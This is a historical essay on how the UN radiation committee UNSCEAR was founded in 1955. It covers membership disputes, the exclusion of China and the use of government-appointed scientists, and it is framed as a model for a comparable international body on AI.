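# National delegations and scientific agreement in UNSCEAR during the Cold War, and the case for a similar AI body

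## The fallout dispute and the creation of UNSCEAR

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviews the evidence on how much ionizing radiation people receive and how it affects them. The UN General Assembly created it on 3 December 1955, during an international dispute over nuclear weapons tests, and gave seats to fifteen states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Each government chose its own scientists. The committee is an assessment body, meaning it evaluates existing research for governments but does not set regulations.

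Scientists from rival governments agreed on long technical reports in UNSCEAR during the Cold War. Whether American and Chinese scientists could do the same for artificial intelligence (AI) depends partly on how the committee reached agreement and what its members were arguing about.

### Radiation, dose and fallout

Ionizing radiation, which includes X-rays and the rays and particles that radioactive atoms give off, has enough energy to knock electrons off atoms. This can damage the molecules in living cells, including DNA. The dose is the amount of radiation that a body or an organ absorbs. Delegates in the 1950s measured it in roentgens, while the unit now in use is the millisievert. One roentgen of X-rays or gamma rays corresponds very roughly to 10 millisieverts.

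Everyone receives some radiation from nature. Percy Spender of Australia added up the sources for the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles political and security questions (*First Committee, 777th Meeting*, 1955). Over thirty years at sea level, he said, a person absorbs about 1.5 roentgens from cosmic rays, up to 3 from soil and rock depending on the district, and about 1 from potassium, for a total of 2.5 to 5.5. Medical X-rays might add half a roentgen in a country with good health services. Such sums usually cover thirty years because people have generally had their children by about that age, and radiation received afterward cannot affect heredity. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted in 1957 that moving from a wooden house to a brick one could double a low natural dose.

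Fallout is radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion. Some of it comes down within hours, near the site. A hydrogen bomb also throws debris into the stratosphere, where it can stay for months or years before it settles over the whole world. The ingredient that most worried scientists was strontium-90, which loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. Chemically it resembles calcium, so it passes from soil to grass, from grass to milk, and from milk into growing bones. In a 1957 debate at the UN General Assembly, one delegate put the average deposit on the earth's surface at 12.7 millicuries per square kilometre by the end of 1956, up from an earlier 2.9. (A millicurie is the quantity of a radioactive substance in which 37 million atoms decay each second.)

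Radiation can cause somatic harm, such as leukaemia or bone cancer, in the exposed person. It can also cause genetic harm in descendants, when it alters the DNA in a parent's reproductive cells and a child inherits the mutation. Strontium-90 in bone was mainly a somatic concern. Caesium-137, which nuclear explosions also produce, was more of a genetic concern because it spreads through the soft tissues and emits penetrating gamma rays.

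### The threshold question

A threshold is a dose below which a given harm does not occur. Acute radiation sickness has one, which American government scientists of the period put at about 100 roentgens in a single exposure. Worldwide fallout exposed people to far less than that, so the argument was about cancer and mutations.

An example with invented numbers shows why it mattered whether there was a threshold dose below which radiation caused no cancer. Suppose that one roentgen gives a fatal cancer to one person in 10,000, that the risk is proportional to the dose, and that fallout eventually gives a hundredth of a roentgen to everyone on earth, about 2.8 billion people in 1955. Each person's added risk is then one in a million, and fallout causes 2,800 deaths. If the cancer instead has a threshold, and natural radiation and fallout together stay below it, fallout causes no deaths.

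If there were a threshold, governments could keep testing up to some limit without harming anyone far from the site, but without one, every test does additional harm, however many came before it. Doctors could not settle the matter by counting patients, because the 2,800 cancers in the example would look the same as the millions that occur anyway.

"A negligible risk" and "thousands of deaths" can therefore describe the same estimate. American officials tended to compare the risk to an individual with the risks of ordinary life. Critics of testing counted the people who might be harmed, or objected to comparing fallout with natural radiation. V. K. Krishna Menon, who spoke for India at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955), was not reassured that humans already lived in a sea of radiation, because an increase above the level to which they had adapted might do damage.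 He also said that there was no threshold for mutations.

Most geneticists agreed with him about mutations. Since Hermann Muller's X-ray experiments on fruit flies in the 1920s, they had generally found that mutations rise in proportion to dose. But nobody had shown this in people at the doses that fallout delivered, and there was even less evidence that cancer followed the same pattern. Spender conceded that doctors and geneticists disagreed about the levels at which genetic effects would appear, and thought that a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess them. Pierson Dixon, the British delegate, said it was hard to get a consensus even among one country's geneticists. The state of the science alone therefore made an agreed international report far from certain in 1955.

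### Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded about 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected, and the wind carried the fallout east over inhabited islands. The people on Rongelap received about 175 roentgens, enough to make them ill. On Utirik, some 200 miles from the site, 157 people received about 14 roentgens, several times the natural radiation dose over thirty years according to Spender's figures.

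A Japanese tuna boat, the Fukuryu Maru (Lucky Dragon), was fishing outside the zone the Americans had closed to shipping when radioactive ash fell on its crew of 23. They came home with radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

Until then a government could treat the hazards of its tests as a matter for its own safety officers, but now a test had injured citizens of another country on the high seas. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill" on testing within weeks. The Asian and African governments that met at Bandung in April 1955 asked for an end to tests, and in July eighteen Nobel laureates warned governments about nuclear war. Poland's delegate cited both appeals in the UN General Assembly that autumn. He argued that protecting the people who took part in a test did not address the danger shown at Bikini, which reached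 250 kilometres away and could last for months.

### What the governments wanted from a study

The United States wanted research but no halt to testing. In June 1955 an interagency review concluded that a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests would not serve American interests, except as part of a wider disarmament agreement with safeguards, and President Eisenhower approved that conclusion. On 22 June his government announced that it would ask the United Nations to pool the world's knowledge of radiation and health. Its memorandum to the General Assembly already stated that "properly safeguarded nuclear testing does not constitute a threat to human health". Menon quoted this statement in the Assembly and disputed it.

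Britain took much the same position. Dixon saw no reason to separate fallout from the radiation that peaceful atomic energy would produce, since both were ionizing and might cause mutations. He also held that military questions had no place in the debate. The British had considered proposing a test moratorium, at least as a tactic. In October 1954 Harold Caccia, a senior diplomat, suggested to the State Department that the West could offer Moscow a moratorium with no risk that it would accept, and gain some propaganda advantage.

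Moscow wanted the Assembly to oppose testing. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, said that radiation from bombs and radiation from peaceful uses were as different as a hurricane and a fan. The Soviet Union was itself testing throughout this period. On 23 November 1955 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, announced the largest Soviet explosion to date, in the megaton range, and three days later Nikita Khrushchev boasted of the bomb's "unprecedented might" on a visit to Bangalore. A week after that, at the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), Kuznetsov supported the resolution but listed its failure to address tests among its serious weaknesses.

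India had added its own agenda item on spreading information about the effects of test explosions. Menon denied any political aim, though he also backed an amendment from Indonesia and Syria on the explosions because it matched India's standing position. He thought countries with no stake in atomic weapons might be the best qualified to examine the facts. Dixon thanked Sweden for being one of the first governments to suggest an international study.

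A study was probably the most that all sides could accept. It let the United States and Britain respond to public alarm without changing their test programmes, while the Soviet Union and India had reason to expect that the published evidence would strengthen the case against testing.

### Resolution 913 (X) and the first sessions

The First Committee approved the draft resolution, *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), on 7 November. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 3 December 1955, as resolution 913 (X). Some later publications incorrectly date the adoption to 3 December 1956, by which time UNSCEAR had already met twice.

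After a dispute over membership, the resolution named fifteen states and invited each to send a scientist, with alternates and advisers. The scientists were to collect what governments knew about radiation levels and effects, put it into usable form, identify gaps in research and report every year, but not to decide whether the tests should continue.

The committee held its first session at UN headquarters in New York from 14 to 23 March 1956. The opening date comes from the committee's own account in the UN General Assembly's *Premier rapport annuel du Comité scientifique pour l'étude des effets des radiations* (1956), and the closing date from *UNSCEAR*, a short history from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The minutes of one American advisory body wrongly place the first meeting in April. The session was closed to the public, but American officials still expected "political maneuvering"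 over the absence of the People's Republic of China, as the Operations Coordinating Board's *Briefing Note re Status Report Item 24.b* (1956) shows. The board, which oversaw the execution of Eisenhower's foreign policy, received the note on opening day.

The members spent most of that session on scope and organisation. They chose five subjects: genetics, the effects of radiation from inside and outside the body, natural radioactivity, medical and occupational exposure, and contamination of the environment. They then asked governments for data. By the next session, twenty-four governments and the World Meteorological Organization had sent fifty reports. The United States sent a study of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors. Sweden's fifteen-part submission included data on the rise in gamma radiation from powdered milk and beef between 1953 and 1956, and the Soviet Union sent measurements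 of strontium-90 in the air.

The committee therefore began work on the data themselves at its second session, from 22 October to 2 November 1956. The opening date comes from the caption to a UN photograph of 24 October, *Second Session of Atomic Radiation Scientific Committee* (1956). One of the committee's priorities was the amount of strontium-90 in human skeletons, especially those of children.

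### Three ways to staff an assessment body

A dispute over expenses produced the clearest statement of what kind of body UNSCEAR was. A budget committee had agreed that the United Nations should pay for the fifteen members' travel and subsistence, an estimated $43,000. James Wadsworth of the United States objected in the General Assembly on the day it created UNSCEAR. He said that governments would designate the scientists and that the scientists would represent those governments. If the United Nations paid their daily allowances, he argued, people might wrongly think that the scientists were advising the Secretary-General or serving in "their personal capacities".

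National delegations are the first way to staff an assessment body. Each government nominates experts, who speak for it. Brazil's delegate argued for this approach at the UN General Assembly in November 1955, saying that a committee of countries could draw on all the resources of each country, while a committee of individuals would have only what each member could contribute, however distinguished. This was a strong argument in this field because governments ran the bomb tests and many of the monitoring stations. The obvious drawback is that delegates may have to defend positions they did not reach as scientists.

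In the second arrangement, experts serve in a personal capacity and represent no government, even if a government nominated them. In 1955, for example, Detlev Bronk, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, brought together about a hundred scientists to study the biological effects of radiation, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Some were government employees or senior government advisers, but they took part as individual citizens. The pathologist Shields Warren led one of the academy's panels as an individual while also representing the United States on UNSCEAR. A group like the academy's is free to write what it likes, but governments have no obligation to consider its findings.

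The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988, works in a third way. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the panel's bureau of elected scientists selects them, and the authors draft the assessment independently. Government delegates then review the summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on every sentence before the panel publishes it. Governments therefore bargain over the wording at the end, with the authors present, whereas a government that sends a delegation to UNSCEAR has its own scientist taking part from the first draft.

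## Choosing the member states

In the autumn of 1955 eight governments, including the United States, Britain and Australia, submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee. It proposed eleven members for the new body: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union. Seven of them already sat on the advisory committee for that summer's Geneva conference on peaceful atomic energy, and Brazil's delegate said that his country had been included for this reason.

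The list contained four English-speaking countries, one from Latin America and none from Africa or the Arab world. Within days it had grown to fifteen countries.

### From eleven to fifteen

Pierson Dixon of Britain defended the smaller number. He told the UN General Assembly's First Committee on 4 November that the first task was to bring together eminent scientists whom their colleagues around the world respected. He thought that eleven, with alternates and advisers, could work most efficiently. Argentina had complained that no member spoke Spanish, but Dixon answered that a member could call on scientists from neighbouring countries, as Denmark expected Sweden to do for Scandinavia. James Wadsworth of the United States said that a larger committee would be unwieldy, and that scientific effectiveness had to come first in a body with no economic, political or social questions to settle.

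This argument would have been more convincing if the eleven had been the countries strongest in the field. The list left out Norway and the Netherlands, which had run a joint reactor since 1951, but included Brazil and Czechoslovakia, which had no reactor. The sponsors had evidently considered politics already, so the question was how much more to let it influence the choice.

V. K. Krishna Menon of India wanted to avoid "an oligarchy in the field of atomic energy" and proposed adding Egypt and Mexico. He thought uncommitted countries might judge the facts best because a government that tests bombs has an interest in what a study of fallout concludes, though he did not accuse American or Soviet scientists of bias. But the uncommitted countries also had fewer instruments and specialists. Menon had told the UN General Assembly two days earlier that the committee's composition concerned the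 entire world and not only the countries with the equipment. That is a good reason for the public to trust a wider committee, but it does not show that a wider committee would do better science. Countries without bombs were also not necessarily neutral, since India itself was campaigning against the tests.

The successful proposal was an amendment by the twenty Latin American delegations to add Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico. Ecuador's delegate, José Trujillo, introduced it and argued that geography, language and democracy should count as well as science. Brazil co-sponsored the amendment even though it already had a seat. Wadsworth said he deeply regretted having to oppose it.

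He and Dixon lost. The text that the First Committee sent to the Assembly on 7 November named fifteen states, and both governments supported it. They probably did so because the amendment's sponsors alone held a third of the votes in the United Nations, which then had sixty members. Washington also usually relied on those delegations to keep the People's Republic of China out of the organisation, so it had reason not to oppose them over four seats on a scientific committee.

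### The balance among the fifteen

The table sorts the fifteen by their alliances and by what they had built by the end of 1955.

| | Nuclear weapons | Working reactor, no weapons | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | United States, United Kingdom | Canada, France | Belgium |
| Other treaty allies of the United States | | | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Japan, Mexico |
| Warsaw Pact | Soviet Union | | Czechoslovakia |
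| Allied with neither side | | Sweden | Egypt, India |

The United States and its allies held ten of the fifteen seats. The Soviet Union could count on Czechoslovakia, but even if Egypt, India and Sweden had always sided with it, it would have lost each vote ten to five.

The Soviet Union could, however, have refused to join. The only other countries that had exploded nuclear weapons, the United States and Britain, were NATO allies. Without the Soviet Union, the committee would have consisted mostly of Western governments judging the hazards of their own tests, with no measurements from the largest country on earth. Moscow could easily have dismissed anything reassuring in its reports. The threat of staying away was credible because in 1950 the Soviet delegate had boycotted the Security Council for more than six months over who should occupy China's seat. The Western majority therefore had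 a reason not to use its votes freely, and the Soviet Union could still leave after joining.

The four added members also brought new concerns to the committee. In June 1958 A. Halawani of the United Arab Republic (the union of Egypt and Syria) warned that French tests in the Sahara would endanger African countries because sandstorms would spread the contamination. France did not explode its first bomb there until 1960. None of the original eleven countries had as direct a reason to raise the matter.

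### Keeping Beijing out

The Soviet Union also wanted Romania and the People's Republic of China as members. Vasily Kuznetsov argued that without China the committee would lose the experience of Chinese scientists and all information from a vast area. Neither country belonged to the United Nations, but that alone did not rule out a seat, since the draft contained a special paragraph inviting the government of Japan, which was not a UN member either, to take part.

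China was different because two governments claimed to represent it. The Nationalist government on Taiwan occupied China's seat in the United Nations, and the United States led the effort to keep it there. Inviting scientists from Beijing would have implied that the communist government could speak for China in a UN body. Dixon said that a United Nations inquiry had to respect the organisation's decisions on who represented its members. The Soviet proposal failed, and the committee had no Chinese member of either kind. (Romania joined the United Nations eleven days after the Assembly created the committee, but has never had a seat on it.)

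India tried to let the scientific committee receive data from countries that could not be members. The resolution limited the committee to reports "furnished by States Members of the United Nations or members of the specialized agencies", such as the World Health Organization, which excluded mainland China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam. The First Committee had already rejected India's attempt to delete the restriction, but on 3 December Menon brought two amendments to the full UN General Assembly. One would have let the scientific committee receive information from any source, and the other would have removed a similar limit on how its documents circulated.

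Menon pointed out that the resolution concerned radiation's effects on "man and his environment", regardless of national borders. He said that nobody would restrict weather measurements or research on disease germs by political status, and that the committee's distinguished scientists could be trusted to handle whatever they received. He added that the change would not affect any decision about United Nations membership. Kuznetsov supported him. Wadsworth replied that the amendments reopened political issues that the Assembly had settled, and Dixon would not change Britain's position.

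The Assembly rejected the amendment on receiving data by 28 votes to 21, with 8 abstentions, and the one on circulating documents by 30 to 22, with 7 abstentions. The first would have passed if four countries had voted for it instead of against it. The Soviet bloc had only five votes in the Assembly, so most of the support for India came from outside the bloc.

In its briefing note, the Operations Coordinating Board predicted manoeuvring over China's absence from the first session and trouble over receiving Chinese fallout reports. The US government thus regarded even Chinese measurements as a diplomatic difficulty.

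### What the exclusion cost

When the UN General Assembly's First Committee discussed UNSCEAR's first full report (*First Committee, 1011th Meeting*, 1958), India's delegate, Arthur Lall, praised the report but said that UNSCEAR, through no fault of its own, had received no information from a large part of the world. A few countries had supplied the main data, which he called "grossly inadequate" for calculating world averages. Strontium-90 had fallen mostly between 10 and 50 degrees north, and countries reported considerably different values for that band.

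Nearly all of China's roughly 650 million people lived in that band, though Lall did not name the country. They made up more than a fifth of humanity, and most of them ate mainly grain. Valerian Zorin of the Soviet Union told the same meeting that people who ate mainly rice and wheat took in far more strontium than Europeans and North Americans, who got theirs mainly through milk. Zorin was arguing against American tests, but the mechanism he described was real, because a cow passes only a small part of the strontium in its feed into its milk. As committee members, Japan and India could report on Asian diets, but not on Chinese soil, harvests or bones.

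The gap mattered less for worldwide fallout, since stations in other countries could measure it. This remained true when China exploded 22 devices in the atmosphere between 1964 and 1980, all while outside the committee, because other countries' instruments picked up the debris. It was much harder to learn how much radiation people living near the Chinese test site had received without China's help.

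### Later enlargements

The General Assembly has enlarged the committee four times.

| Year | Resolution | States added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 3154 C (XXVIII) | West Germany, Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan | 20 |
| 1986 | 41/62 B | China | 21 |
| 2011 | 66/70 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, Republic of Korea, Spain, Ukraine | 27 |
| 2021 | 76/75 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates | 31 |

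According to UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (1977), the Assembly authorised up to five new members in 1973 and left the choice to its president, who consulted the chairmen of the regional groups. The president chose one from each of the five groups, through which UN members share out posts. New members soon held office in the sessions that prepared the 1977 report, with Peru supplying the rapporteur for one and Poland for two. The last of these sessions had a Czechoslovak chairman, a West German vice-chairman and an Indian rapporteur.

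China was not among the five, although Beijing had held China's seat in the United Nations since 1971. The recognition dispute therefore explains only the first sixteen of China's thirty-one years outside the committee. The Assembly invited China to join in December 1986, seven months after the Chernobyl reactor accident in Soviet Ukraine.

### Geography against expertise, 2006–2011

The argument of 1955 resumed in 2006, when the General Assembly, in resolution 61/109, gave states a limited time to say whether they wanted to join. Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain and Ukraine asked to join, and their scientists began attending as observers. The Assembly also asked for objective criteria that would apply to both existing and new members.

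The existing members were reluctant to expand, and told the Assembly in 2010 that twenty-one was an appropriate size for a body that relied largely on consensus among scientists. They thought some of the six would be useful, but that a large increase might make the committee less efficient. Instead, they offered to invite outside experts for particular subjects. The committee's chairman, Norman Gentner of Canada, suggested that new members might replace old ones. When Belarus cited the growing demand for nuclear power as a reason to expand, he replied that more reactors did not mean more people able to assess their effects on health.

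Pakistan argued for geographical representation in a debate summarised in the United Nations' *Amid ‘Renaissance of Nuclear Energy’, Users Eager to Evaluate Risk* (2010). Its delegate said that the committee's original fifteen members had made up nearly 20 per cent of the UN's membership. That is correct if the total includes the sixteen countries that joined later in December 1955; on the day of the vote the share was a quarter. By 2010 the committee's share had fallen to about 11 per cent. Ukraine complained that it had lived with the Chernobyl accident for 24 years, yet as an observer it had no part in the committee's decisions.

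The criteria were awkward to apply to existing members. Belarus said that one of them had contributed nothing. India protested that, one day before the 2010 session opened, it had been asked to account for itself under the new criteria because it had not supplied the data requested, although it had proved its scientific ability. Its delegate said that security concerns could oblige a state to withhold information, and ruled out sharing a seat with a neighbour. Indonesia warned that judging which states should belong would itself politicise the committee. A test of expertise strict enough to exclude some of the applicants might therefore have threatened states that had been members for decades, and there was no obvious way to remove them.

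In December 2011 the Assembly admitted all six, which put Ukraine and Russia on the committee together.

### Size, balance and a disputed rival

A similar body would need a limit on the number of member states, and UNSCEAR's members twice set theirs too low. Britain and the United States thought that more than eleven states would be unwieldy, but a committee of fifteen produced the six major reports from 1958 to 1972, and a committee of twenty produced the next one in 1977. The number of states is also a poor guide to the number of people involved. By 2010 the members together were sending more than 100 experts a year. According to UNSCEAR, groups of specialists did most of the work on its major reports, discussing papers from a small secretariat. An extra delegation adds little to the burden in such groups, but it matters more at the end, when one more government can withhold its consent.

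Equal numbers for rival blocs seem unnecessary, since the Soviet Union took part with only two of fifteen seats. It could accept so few because its absence would have hurt the others. A weaker state that was equally outnumbered would need some other protection, such as a consensus rule. Members outside both alliances are worth including partly for the concerns they bring, but the designer should not assume they are impartial.

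The choice is harder when a rival's legal status is in dispute, but a body can use a country's data without making it a member. India's amendment would have let the committee use Chinese measurements without giving Beijing a seat or a vote. Beijing might have refused to help a body that would not admit it, and the committee would have had no Chinese scientists present to question about how they took the measurements. But the amendment would have placed very little burden on the committee, and it was the only proposal before the Assembly that separated the use of evidence from the dispute over recognition.

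## Choosing and instructing the scientists

Neither the General Assembly nor the Secretary-General could reject a scientist chosen by one of the fifteen governments, so a government could send its best radiologist, a trusted official, or someone who was both.

### Why the Assembly appointed countries

The field already had a body of individual experts, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). Radiologists had founded it in Stockholm in 1928, and it recommended exposure limits for people who worked with X-rays and radium. When the UN General Assembly's First Committee met on 4 November 1955, Vasily Kuznetsov of the Soviet Union named the ICRP among the organisations already studying the problem. None of that afternoon's speakers suggested giving the ICRP the new committee's work or staffing the committee with individual experts, as the ICRP was.

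Brazil argued for appointing countries because a state brings all its resources and a person only himself. This argument was strongest for data, since much of the best evidence on fallout came from government programmes, some of them secret. Since 1953 the US Atomic Energy Commission had been running Project Sunshine, which measured strontium-90 in soil, food and human bodies from around the world. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, revealed its existence only in January 1956, two months before UNSCEAR first met. A Swedish or Indian physicist who joined an international panel as an individual in 1955 might not have known to ask for the Sunshine data.

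The United Nations could have collected its own data. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines told the UN General Assembly on 3 December that it might set up a monitoring service, with posts wherever the national networks left gaps. He also wondered whether the countries testing bombs might invite the new committee to observe the tests. But he did not press for the monitoring service. Without one, the committee would depend on whatever data governments chose to hand over, which was a good reason to give those governments a part in the work.

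Recruiting individual scientists from the Soviet Union would also have been hard, because the government decided which of its citizens could travel abroad. A Soviet professor whom the Secretary-General invited by name might have had a more independent title, but he could have reached New York only with his government's approval.

### One scientist or several

The sponsors' draft asked each government to name "one scientist". V. K. Krishna Menon of India objected and wanted the text to say "scientists". He said that one person could not do the work alone and would have to nominate his own colleagues. Governments would then in effect be giving up their power to choose their representatives, which they did not do for other international conferences.

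Pierson Dixon of Britain thought this might make the committee unwieldy. He liked a Canadian suggestion that each scientist be allowed alternates and advisers, because the eminent scientists he hoped for would probably have heavy commitments at home. He opposed an Indian proposal to drop "scientific" from the committee's title, because such people would also need an assurance that the work was essentially scientific. Menon did not insist, though he said he assumed the committee would not be an academic body promoting science for its own sake.

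Menon was the delegate most worried about an atomic oligarchy, yet he asked for tighter government control over each delegation. A government that named the whole team could choose its members for any reason, whereas a single eminent scientist named by the government might pick colleagues on merit. Menon probably saw no contradiction, since his concern was that the nuclear powers might dominate the other governments.

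The Assembly kept "one scientist", with alternates and advisers. In practice governments sent teams, as Menon had expected they would need to.

### The travel money

The Assembly's advisers on budgets had recommended that governments pay the members' $43,000 in travel and subsistence, but its budget committee rejected that advice in favour of having the United Nations pay. Dixon said the organisation's principle and practice was for governments to pay where members represented them, and he called the payment an unnecessary misuse of United Nations funds. James Wadsworth added that it would set an undesirable precedent for other governmental committees, and asked the budget committee to reconsider at its second reading.

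The sum was trivial, about $2,870 a member, but Wadsworth cared about what the payment implied. He asked that, whatever happened to the money, nobody be left confused about the committee's "governmental character". A month earlier, he and Dixon had defended a small membership by arguing that scientific effectiveness came first. A delegate can be both a good scientist and a government's representative as long as the evidence does not embarrass the government. When it does, he has to choose between the two roles, and Wadsworth's position was that a delegate represented his government.

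By 1973 the United Nations was paying for delegates' travel and subsistence. When the General Assembly made room for five more members on UNSCEAR that year, its budget committee accepted an estimate of $14,000 for these expenses, or $2,800 per member, almost the same as in 1955. UNSCEAR (1994) still listed the people who attended its sessions as members of national delegations, so the payments had not turned them into independent experts.

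The 1955 estimate covered only the fifteen members. Governments would presumably have had to pay for any alternates and advisers themselves, which would have made large delegations easier for rich countries than for poor ones.

### Whom the governments sent

The table gives one early representative from each of six countries.

| Country | Representative | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Shields Warren | Pathologist at a Boston hospital and Harvard |
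| Soviet Union | Andrei Lebedinsky | Director of the health ministry's Institute of Biophysics, Moscow |
| United Kingdom | W. V. Mayneord | Physicist at the Royal Marsden cancer hospital, London |
| Sweden | Rolf Sievert | Head of the radiophysics laboratory at Stockholm's radium hospital |
| India | V. R. Khanolkar | Director of the Indian Cancer Research Centre, Bombay |
| Australia | D. J. Stevens | Director of the Commonwealth X-ray and Radium Laboratory |

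All six worked in medicine or radiation protection, and none was a diplomat or a weapons designer. If classed by employer alone, most of the committee's leading figures would count as health scientists with no stake in nuclear weapons.

That would be misleading in at least three of the six cases. Warren had been the first director of the Atomic Energy Commission's Division of Biology and Medicine. The Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine (1955), which advised the same commission, recorded him as its vice-chairman at a meeting that ended the day before the Assembly created UNSCEAR. He still held that position in late May 1956, after representing the United States at UNSCEAR's first session (Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine, 1956). So he was advising the agency that made and tested American bombs while helping to assess what the tests did to people. Lebedinsky's institute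 looked after the health of workers in the Soviet nuclear weapons industry. Stevens sat on the committee that advised the Australian government on the safety of British bomb tests in Australia.

These ties were also part of the men's qualifications. In the 1950s a doctor who wanted to study large radiation doses in people, or a physicist who wanted to measure fresh fallout, usually needed money and permission from an atomic programme. The American commission alone was sponsoring more than 300 projects on radiation and fallout by 1957. A rule against delegates with these ties would have excluded many of the people who knew the most.

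At a congressional hearing in 1962, while UNSCEAR was finishing its second major report, the chairman, Chet Holifield, asked Charles Dunham of the Atomic Energy Commission who UNSCEAR's members were and what standing they had as scientists. Dunham supplied a list, printed in *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*. The entries for Argentina, Australia, Belgium and Brazil name eleven people. Five worked at universities, three at an atomic energy agency, one (Stevens) at a government health laboratory and one at a defence research laboratory. The list gives no employer for the eleventh.

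The four countries differed more than the totals show. Argentina and Brazil had received the same invitation, but all three Argentines worked for their National Commission of Atomic Energy, while all four Brazilians were academics. The Brazilians included the head of biology at the University of São Paulo and Francis Roser, a Jesuit priest who directed a physics institute in Rio de Janeiro. Brazil's atomic programme was smaller than Argentina's, which may explain some of the difference.

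Belgium's first entry is J. A. Cohen, who worked at the Dutch defence laboratory in Rijswijk. The Netherlands had no seat of its own, so Belgium was calling on a neighbour's scientist, as Dixon had suggested in 1955.

Several of the same people also held more than one role. Dan Beninson, one of the three Argentines, had worked in the committee's secretariat in New York. His friend Bo Lindell told Higuchi (2012), in *ICRP Oral History Project*, that Beninson travelled around the member states in that job. Lindell, who was then working for Sievert in Stockholm, arrived at the secretariat just as Beninson was leaving. Sievert chaired UNSCEAR from 1958 to 1960 while also chairing the ICRP. Within two or three years, a scientist might speak for a government, draft for the United Nations and give his private opinion at the ICRP, often to the same colleagues.

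Governments chose the delegates, but the delegates chose their own officers and seem to have avoided contests for the posts. Lindell told Higuchi that a vice-chairman normally moved up to chairman in the ICRP, as in UNSCEAR, and that passing one over would have been embarrassing. There were exceptions, but the six sessions that led to the 1994 report fit his description. Every two sessions, the vice-chairman became chairman and the rapporteur became vice-chairman. The five people who held these posts came from Australia, Belgium, Canada, Peru and Sweden, none of which had nuclear weapons. Filling posts this way does not guarantee the ablest chairman, but it removes one source of dispute between rival governments.

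### Instructions from home

The resolution set no rules on instructions to delegates. Because the delegates represented their governments, a government could in principle dictate its delegate's position on any point, including scientific measurements such as the amount of strontium in milk.

Governments probably did not instruct their delegates on most of the numbers. The first two sessions each lasted less than two weeks. A delegate who cabled home before accepting each figure would have held up fourteen others, and few foreign ministries had anyone who could have answered him. On ordinary scientific questions, such as whether a laboratory had measured something properly, he would usually have had to rely on his own judgement and that of his advisers.

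A scientist on a national delegation had much less freedom to release data. The committee asked governments for their reports, and a scientist who knew of classified measurements could not share them without permission. He also could not treat wording related to nuclear tests as a purely scientific matter. American officials exchanged cables about such wording in the 1958 draft.

Washington's early preparations suggest a similar division. Richard Hirsch of the Operations Coordinating Board had prepared a note on the committee's membership and terms of reference by 11 January 1956, two months before the first session. These were diplomatic matters, like the board's worries about China. Warren and the Atomic Energy Commission largely handled the biology, although the government could still influence it.

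Genetics must have been awkward for the Soviet delegates, who could not easily please both their country's diplomats and its official biologists. In 1948 their government had endorsed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the theory that genes carry heredity, and many geneticists had lost their posts. Lysenko still had official support in 1956. But Soviet diplomats were telling the United Nations that fallout endangered human life, and much of the evidence about small doses came from the genetics that Lysenko condemned.

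A government that picks the right scientist may not need to instruct him. In the summer of 1955 the US Atomic Energy Commission kept a paper by the geneticist Hermann Muller off the programme of the Geneva conference on peaceful atomic energy. Muller had won a Nobel Prize for his fruit-fly experiments and was a prominent voice on the genetic dangers of radiation. The National Academy of Sciences put him on its genetics panel soon afterwards. Excluding a scientist leaves much less evidence than a cable ordering a delegate to change his vote, so historians who find few instructions to a delegation cannot conclude that its government did not interfere with the science.

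### Representatives or individuals

State nomination clearly helped with access to data, although its effect is easy to overstate. Americans on the academy's panels could learn a good deal about American fallout through colleagues with government posts, but they had no comparable source on the Soviet programme. A committee of scientists appointed as individuals would probably have obtained nearly as much Western data but much less Soviet data.

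Choosing the scientists also gave governments a share in the result. If an academy panel contradicted Washington's assurances about its tests, officials could disregard it. Both Washington and Moscow would find it harder to dismiss a report that their own representative had helped to write and had accepted. However, a government could accept an estimate of how many people its tests might harm and still decide that the tests were worth it. Both the United States and the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric testing after accepting the committee's first report.

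The drawback was that the governments under examination helped to choose their examiners. Having scientists serve as individuals would not necessarily have removed this problem, as the ICRP's history shows. In 1949 American, British and Canadian specialists agreed among themselves on a weekly limit of 0.3 roentgens for people who worked with radiation. At the radiologists' congress in London the next year, Sievert and a German colleague argued for 0.1. The specialists from the three countries held to 0.3 as a bloc, though nobody had sent them as representatives, and the ICRP adopted their figure. They may simply have thought the lower limit unnecessary, but their governments had built the atomic bomb together, and the higher limit was easier for an atomic industry to meet.

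Independence was also expensive. In 1952 ICRP members decided against placing the commission under a government or a United Nations agency because they feared losing their freedom. Sievert then spent years looking for private money for a larger organisation. His 1953 plan would have chosen up to sixty scientists on merit, whatever their nationality, but it also gave seats on the administrative committee to the countries that paid for it, which he expected to be West Germany, Britain, France, Sweden and the United States. He did not get the money, and by 1958 he was proposing to merge the ICRP and UNSCEAR into a single United Nations agency, the kind of arrangement he had tried for years to avoid. In 1960 the ICRP finally obtained about $70,000 a year from the Ford Foundation, enough to keep it independent on a modest scale.

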